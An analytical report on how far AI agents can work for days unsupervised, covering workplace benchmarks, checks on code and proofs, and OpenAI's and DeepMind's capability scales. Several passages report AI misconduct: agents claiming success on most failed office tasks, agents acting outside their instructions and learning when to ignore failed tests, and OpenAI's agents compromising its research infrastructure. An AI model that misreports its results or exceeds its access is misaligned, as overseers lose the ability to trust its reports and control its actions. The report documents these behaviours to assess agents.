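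Scores on more recent tests vary widely. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where agents had to keep up with changing responsibilities and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the others scored below 20%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark covering fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design, on which the best model scored only 12%. Its makers meant it to be difficult for the strongest models, so the 12% can't be read as the share of professional work that AI can do.

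A correct answer can also fall short of professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax cases with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Under US rules, she can avoid tax on up to $250,000 of her gain if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates qualified, but didn't mention that she would lose the exemption around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale fell through. Surge AI sells data for training and testing models, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but most clients would expect a tax adviser to mention that deadline.

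### When code passes the tests

Automated tests can miss the same kind of fault in software. In 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers read the passing code and judged that none of it was ready to use as it stood. The code typically did what the task asked, but the agent had written too few tests, left out documentation or made the code hard to maintain.

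METR repeated the comparison in March 2026 with newer agents, including some from late 2025. Maintainers of the software projects reviewed code that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected about half of it. That is an improvement on the earlier comparison, in which reviewers rejected everything, although the tasks and reviewers were different. The agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer normally would.

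That difference may explain much of Holloran's much higher acceptance rate. Holloran's agents use newer models, but their work also goes through several rounds of review before a person sees it. Carlini, whose compiler depended on tests, likewise warns that people readily take passing tests as a sign that the work is complete, and that they are usually wrong. Tests of the finished work can also miss what an agent did while producing it, and some agents have acted outside their instructions.

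### Why a good check helps so much

These results suggest that agents can work for a long time when a program can check their work and the goal doesn't change. The check seems to matter more, since the shop and office tasks also had fixed goals.

A simple calculation shows how much difference a check can make. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability *e*. If *e* is 5%, the chance that an unchecked agent gets everything right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Now suppose that the agent can check each step, that the check catches a share *c* of the mistakes and never rejects correct work, and that the agent tries again until the check passes. The chance that a step is wrong after passing the check is

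*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

If the check catches 80% of mistakes, about 1% of accepted steps are wrong, and the whole job succeeds about 35% of the time. If it catches 99%, the job succeeds about 95% of the time. The improvement comes from the better check, since the agent is equally capable in both cases.

Longer jobs need better checks. At the same 5% error rate, a check that catches 99% of mistakes would still let about 16 errors into a proof with 29,511 theorems, and a single error can ruin a proof. Lean is very close to a perfect check, which helps explain why a project of that size was possible. Carlini also concludes that the tests must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

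This fits most of the evidence. In Epoch's October test, the leading models did best at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst at open-ended ones such as designing informative experiments. METR has found a similar gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgment. The compiler was strongest on what its tests measured, and Project Vend's agent did better once it had to look up its costs.

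### Checkable jobs that agents still fail

Being able to check its work isn't enough for an agent to succeed. The speed of a compiled program is easy to measure, yet the agents' compiler produced slow programs. The 32-kilobyte limit was also clear, and the agents couldn't meet it. The calculation above assumes that an agent will eventually get each step right if it keeps trying, but if a step is beyond its ability, it will keep failing the check.

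Epoch found another case in Slay the Spire, a strategy game that takes a long series of decisions and ends in an obvious win or loss. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, where the result was just as easy to check, it won 17%, whereas top human players win an estimated 85%.

Office software provides a different kind of counterexample. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which agents attempt tasks across several business applications and a program checks whether the records are correct. Agents that failed often reported success anyway. In one analysis, a Claude Opus model did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. Guy's business tasks, which also had checkable results, ended in much the same way.

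In these tests, the program checks the records after the agent has finished, whereas the agents on the Fermat project could submit a proof to Lean, read the error and try again. A job is therefore much better suited to a long run if the agent can use the check while it works and the check helps it find what went wrong. Carlini's comparison with GCC met both conditions, because it showed each agent which files to look at.

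It is harder to find agents that have finished a multi-day job to a professional standard without either a strong automatic check or regular human review. Fable 5.1 can make a basic chart that Epoch's staff will accept, with no program deciding whether it is good enough, but that is a short task. Holloran's agents have worked for months on software whose quality is partly a matter of judgment, but Holloran makes those judgments several times a day.

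The long runs and the office tests can't be compared fairly, however. The Fermat project used dozens of agents and about 43 times as many output tokens as the compiler project, which was itself expensive. Epoch's models had one attempt per task and no team of reviewers. Companies are also more likely to publish long runs that succeed, and even these followed failures. Earlier Opus models, for example, could barely produce a working compiler. With the same resources and several attempts, agents might do considerably better on Epoch's tasks.

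### Do agents just lack context?

Agents may instead fail at office work because they don't know enough about the office. An experienced employee knows which client hates long reports, what went wrong last year and whom to ask about an odd figure. Without that knowledge, even a capable new employee can do poor work in the first week. If this is the main problem, better access to files and conversations would help agents more than a better way to check their work.

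Epoch's test counts against the strongest version of this view, because the models had about as much information as a new employee. Some of their mistakes also could have been avoided without knowing anything about Epoch. A researcher at any organisation should notice that an experiment failed because the models ran out of tokens. The crowded chart is a more doubtful case. The model had seen many examples of Epoch's style, but a designer who works there has also heard years of comments on drafts. Anna's tax deadline follows from public rules and a date she had given the agent.

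New employees usually submit a draft, find out what is wrong with it and do better the next time. In Epoch's test, models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks and nobody to ask. Epoch deliberately left out feedback because it was measuring whether a model could do the job alone, so the test can't show how much the same models would improve after a month of corrections.

Context and checking also overlap. When an editor tells an agent that a chart is too crowded, the agent learns something about the organisation's taste and also gets a check on its work. The best way to separate the two would be to compare agents given extra background, agents given a reliable check, and agents given neither. On the present evidence, a lack of checking explains more than a lack of context, because it accounts for failures on tasks where the agent already had the relevant facts.

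Agents can also lose information they once had, or use it incorrectly. Claude had the employee handbook at the Andon Market and lost it. Holloran's agents write a note whenever something breaks in an interesting way, and after five months they had 98 notes. Some correct earlier notes that turned out to be wrong, including two rules the agents had learned about when to ignore a failed test.

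## OpenAI's five levels and other staged scales

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale whose third level is called "Agents". The report that OpenAI reserved the word "agent" for AI that can act for a user over several days comes from that level. Agents have worked for days on proofs and compilers, but whether they have reached Level 3 depends on how the scale defines it.

### A scale from a company meeting

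Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made the scale public on 11 July 2024, two days after OpenAI presented it at a company-wide meeting. OpenAI's senior leaders had drawn it up to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most tasks better than people. They considered it a work in progress and planned to share it with investors, collect feedback and perhaps change it.

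Bloomberg described the levels in its own words and also reproduced an OpenAI document with a one-line definition of each. The document's definitions, listed in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, are sometimes much easier to satisfy than Bloomberg's descriptions:

| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people |
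| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

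OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, objected that this didn't show how close OpenAI was to AGI, because AGI isn't on the scale and could arrive at Level 4, Level 5 or a later level that OpenAI hadn't listed. The Decoder equated Level 5 with the charter's definition of AGI, which is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but that was the site's own interpretation. Axios suspected that AI companies were "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another". The lack of a marked AGI threshold mattered commercially, because Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

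### Two readings of Level 3

The two versions of Level 3 differ more than those of any other level. "Systems that can take actions" sets no minimum duration, while Bloomberg's version requires several days. Quartz also reported the "several days". The six test systems show how much depends on the wording:

| Test system | Broad reading: can take actions | Strong reading: acts for a user over several days |
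|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only if non-AI systems count | No |
| Scripted office bot | Only if non-AI systems count | No |
| Chatbot with web search | Arguably, since a search is an action | No |
| Coding agent that asks first | Yes | No, since it can't continue without a person |
| Ordering agent | Yes | Only if waiting counts as acting |
| Research system | Yes | Yes |

The broad reading is so easy to satisfy that OpenAI can hardly have meant it literally. ChatGPT could browse the web and run code in 2023, a year before OpenAI told its staff that the company was still at Level 1.

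The strong reading is ambiguous because "several days" could mean running time, elapsed time or task length. If it means running time, an agent that did a week of human work in an hour would not qualify. Neither reading specifies how often the agent must succeed or how much help it can have.

Sam Altman gave a third version in late 2024, in an interview with the investor Garry Tan for *How To Build The Future*. He described agents as able to "go off and do these longer-term tasks", perhaps interacting with their environment many times, working together and asking people for help when they need it. The ordering agent fits this description well, even though it needs a manager's approval. Altman's version is closer than the strong reading to how people use agents, but "longer-term" is no easier to test than "several days".

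### From "Reasoners" to the "AGI era"

OpenAI soon considered itself at Level 2. In September 2024, two weeks after the company introduced its o1 models, which work through a problem before answering, Altman discussed the scale at a T-Mobile event. McKay reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* that Altman linked o1 to Level 2 and expected it to lead rapidly to Level 3. In the interview with Tan, Altman said of Level 2, "We think we got there".

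In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Altman's prediction that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. OpenAI launched Operator the same month, but the agent often stopped to ask for confirmation. OpenAI does not appear to have formally announced reaching Level 3 or higher, or to have published criteria for any of the five levels.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in 2024 that agents would not be reliable until GPT-6. The Decoder equated reliable agents with Level 3. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 but didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on any office task.

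At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had once tried to break the idea into stages, but a scale with published criteria would have allowed a clearer answer.

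OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of staged scale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on a series of capability thresholds. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (strictly, tokens) that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

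(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options each time.

Unlike the five levels, perplexity is at least a numerical measure. Companies could compare scores if they tested their models on the same text and either broke it into tokens the same way or corrected for the difference. But Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first threshold should be or who would check it. A model's perplexity also isn't enough to tell whether an agent will finish a job, since that also depends on the scaffold, the tools and the available checks.

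### A research intern by September 2026

OpenAI has also set deadlines for automating its own research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that in October 2025 Altman set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The deadlines make it easier to hold the company to these goals than to the five levels.

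The first goal began to look achievable before the deadline. When The Information asked about progress towards it, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and reported the result.

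The definition requires less than the strong reading of Level 3. "A few days" here is how long the task would take a person, so an agent that finished it in an hour would count. "Under human direction" allows a researcher to correct the agent as often as necessary, and OpenAI's data suggest that researchers often do. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release systems.

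By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, a widely reported figure that is easy to misread. A workday is eight hours, so this comes to about 25 hours of agent activity per researcher per day. Three agents running alongside each researcher for the full workday would nearly account for that total, and so would about 2,000 runs of 45 seconds, the median length that Anthropic measured in Claude Code. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

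OpenAI's success rates are better evidence. They generally rose between January and July for tasks at several levels of difficulty. But an AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those probably included many that require judgment, the kind of work agents do worst.

The goal also didn't require the agents to behave well, so an agent could be good enough at research to count as an intern and still be unsafe to leave alone. OpenAI reports discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release.

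All this supports a modest version of OpenAI's claim. Its agents do some of an intern's work well enough for researchers to use them every day. The goal for 2028 sounds closer to Level 4, but OpenAI still says the researcher it wants to build would work "under human supervision". So neither goal requires an agent that works alone for days.

### Do the levels arrive in order?

A system may not have to master each level before it can reach the next, although the numbering implies that it does. A taxi company does the work of an organisation, but it may never invent anything or employ anyone with a doctorate. An AI that ran one would be at Level 5 without having passed Level 4, and perhaps without Level 2. A model could also reach Level 4 without Level 3, by discovering a new proof in one long stretch of reasoning without acting in the outside world.

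Two results from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the problem. On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-written, computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues add that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind the proof.

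On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new way to find a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, which researchers had wanted for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three checked, simplified and clarified the result.

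Both results easily meet the document's definition of Level 4, "AI that can aid in invention", and Bloomberg's stricter one as well. They lead to this argument against a strict order:

1. If the levels arrive in strict order, an AI at Level 4 has already mastered Level 3.
2. AI reached Level 4 in the autumn of 2026 at the latest.
3. It was still unclear whether agents could do ordinary professional work for days without supervision, which is what the strong reading of Level 3 seems to require.
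4. So either the levels don't arrive in strict order, or Level 3 requires less than that.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Neither version of Level 3 mentions ordinary professional work. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 11 days with only brief messages from people, so in mathematics AI may well have reached Level 3 before it produced the autumn results. On this view, AI can reach the levels in order within each field, even if it doesn't do so across fields.

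That is a good reply, but it changes what the scale measures. OpenAI told its staff that the company as a whole was at Level 1. If the levels apply to each field separately, a company could be at Level 4 in mathematics, Level 3 in programming and Level 2 in tax advice, so it would have no single overall level.

OpenAI can also defend the levels as rough milestones. Altman introduced them to Tan as "our best guess roughly of the order of things", which is a forecast of their order and doesn't imply that each level depends on the last. As a forecast about language models, it did well. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, o1 in 2024, a wave of agents in 2025 and major mathematical discoveries in 2026. It works less well for AI in general, because DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was helping biologists before ChatGPT existed.

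Altman was unsure how hard it would be to get from Level 3 to Level 4. Before OpenAI released Operator, he told Tan that he had expected this to be much harder than getting from Level 2 to Level 3, and to need "medium-sized or larger new ideas". But a startup called Camfer had used o1 at a hackathon to improve a wing section step by step, from a design that wouldn't fly to one with competitive lift. Altman said that this and a few other demonstrations had convinced him that people could get a great deal of innovation out of existing models by using them creatively.

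The defence of the levels as milestones succeeds, but it gives up the most useful inference from a numbered scale, that a model at one level can also do what the lower levels describe. If the levels are only a forecast, a manager who sees a model prove a new theorem can't conclude that it will also keep a company's accounts correctly for a week.

### Google DeepMind's separate scales

Google DeepMind had proposed a different approach eight months before OpenAI's scale became public. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. A "narrow" system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a "general" one handles a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Both kinds have the same five levels of performance:

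- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Exceptional:** at or above the 99th percentile (originally called "Virtuoso").
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

This avoids much of the problem with order. AlphaFold is a superhuman narrow system, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was an emerging general one, and neither rating can be inferred from the other. Likewise, the Yang–Mills proof could be evidence of superhuman performance at one kind of mathematics without changing the model's rating for office work.

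Autonomy has a scale of its own. Axios noted in 2024 that neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google's mention AI that acts on its own initiative. That is true of the five performance levels, but the same paper includes these levels of autonomy, above a Level 0 at which people use no AI:

| Autonomy level | How the work is divided | Ability that would probably make it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI |
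| 2. Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only on request | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Agent" is therefore the middle of OpenAI's scale and the top of DeepMind's. On DeepMind's scale, the coding agent that asks first would be at most an "Expert", because it leads the work but a person approves every step. The ordering agent would be an "Expert" too. Only the research system comes close to being an "Agent". Morris and colleagues expect even a fully autonomous system to know when to ask people, and to act as they intend without constant oversight.

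According to the paper, greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. This fits the view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy can be a design decision. But the predictions in the table's last column now look too cautious for some tasks. The Fermat agents worked with very little direction, although models from the same year were still failing at office work and so were far from the 99th percentile on most tasks. Lean's checks made up for some of the agents' weaknesses. Morris and colleagues allow for part of this, since they expect general systems to be uneven and to earn more autonomy on the tasks they do best, but their table does not account for the quality of the available checks.

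#### Unfinished thresholds

Nobody can yet use DeepMind's percentiles to grade a model. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on "most cognitive tasks", but Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or set the required share, though they suggest it will be very high but probably not 100%. A model that matched the median skilled adult on 70 tasks out of 100 would pass if "most" meant more than half, but fail if the required share were 90%.

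*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, reaches a similar conclusion. It rates the DeepMind scheme highly for treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but finds its thresholds only partly satisfactory because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It also notes that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests, which leaves a company grading its own products free to revise them.

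The division into narrow and general is also crude, because a model that can program, translate and write essays but can't learn a new skill falls somewhere between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five grades of generality, which fit such cases better.

#### A profile in place of a ladder

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides intelligence into ten faculties instead of ranking systems by level. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

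They propose giving an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has seen the answers, and an independent body should check them. Each faculty gets its own score, so a weakness isn't hidden in an average. For example, a system might outperform 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning.

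An agent that works for a week needs several of these faculties: memory to track its progress, planning to divide up the work, and metacognition to notice when a task is beyond its ability. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their paper describes how to measure AI and does not rate any system.

The comparison group also changed between the two papers, from adults who have the relevant skill in 2023 to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education in 2026. A model that outperformed half of the 2026 group at reasoning wouldn't necessarily reason about contracts as well as the median lawyer. Burnell and colleagues accept that scores on mental faculties can't replace tests of a system in the job it will do. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone for several days would need both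 the scores and the job tests.

### Are the upper levels superhuman?

Another criticism of OpenAI's scale is that its upper levels describe abilities beyond those of humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a system as superintelligent if it greatly outperforms the best human minds across many fields, whether by being faster, thinking better or combining many lesser minds. On this view, an AI that invents things people could not is superintelligent because it thinks better, and one that does the work of a whole organisation is superintelligent because it combines many minds.

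Whether this is right about Level 5 depends on the size of the organisation, which OpenAI's document doesn't specify. A single system that did the work of a car manufacturer would do more than any individual could, though no more than people already do together. One that did the work of a three-person café might not exceed what one very capable person could manage. The two attempts to match the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI with a level also fall short of superintelligence. The Decoder put the definition at Level 5, and Morris and colleagues thought it best matched their Exceptional level, one below Superhuman.

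Level 4 is easier to reach than the criticism suggests. People aid in invention all the time, so an AI doesn't have to be superhuman to do the same. The spanning-tree method is a harder case because the model did something experts had failed to do for decades, but Bostrom's definition requires superhuman performance across many fields, not just on one problem.

The criticism would be more serious if OpenAI had presented all five levels as stages on the way to human ability. Bloomberg's headline mentions "human-level" problem solving, but its report describes the scale as tracking progress towards AI that outperforms people, so upper levels that exceed human ability fit its purpose. The scale's main weakness is that it doesn't show the point at which AI exceeds human ability, since its last comparison with a person is at Level 2. OpenAI now wants limits on how far AI can exceed people, and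 the five levels can't be used to define one.

### A testable Level 3

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), named after a scale that ranks civilisations by energy use, sets numerical thresholds for each stage. An "agentic" language model must score at least 0.5 for autonomy on bounded tasks and use at least three tools, with a 60% success rate when conditions change slightly. A system at the next stage must keep improving for seven days in a row, and one condition for the stage after that covers at least 30 days.

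Fixed automation, such as the scripted office bot, is at the bottom of this scale but needs an autonomy score of 0.95, almost twice the figure for an agent. This makes sense because a script can do all of its narrow job alone. Working without a person therefore can't be the only test for Level 3.

The strong reading of Level 3 could become testable with conditions like these, in which the exact numbers are only illustrative:

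- **Jobs:** at least 100 unfamiliar jobs in one field, each of which would take a professional three working days or more. Some should include waits and changes, such as a supplier raising its price after the manager has approved the order.
- **Help:** the agent may ask for decisions that belong to the user, such as how much to spend, but fails the job if a person has to correct its work.
- **Quality:** clients who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work would accept at least 80% of it. Professionals should do some of the same jobs, in case they can't reach 80% either.
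- **Conduct:** the agent takes no serious action without permission and never reports success on a job it failed.
- **Independence:** an outside organisation chooses and grades the jobs, and publishes the agent's scaffold and costs.

These conditions use task length instead of running time, so they don't penalise a fast agent. The jobs with waits test whether the agent can resume its work days later.

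A company's agent would have to score above 80% in the test to show that its true success rate is above 80%. With 100 independent jobs, an agent whose true rate is exactly 80% has about an 8% chance of passing 86 or more and a 4.7% chance of passing 87 or more. The agent would therefore have to pass at least 87 jobs to meet the usual 5% standard of evidence.

Rare disasters need a larger test. If an agent completes *n* independent jobs without a serious unauthorised action, the highest risk per job that is still consistent with that record, at the same 5% standard, is

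1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or about 3/*n*. A clean record over 100 jobs would rule out only risks above 3% per job. Ruling out a risk of 1% would take 299 jobs, each worth at least three days of a professional's time. That is expensive, but a company could build up part of the record from supervised use, by noting each time a person had to stop the agent from doing something serious.

The test would also have to be repeated for each field. On the evidence so far, agents might pass it for formal proofs but would probably fail it for research and design work like that in Epoch AI's test.
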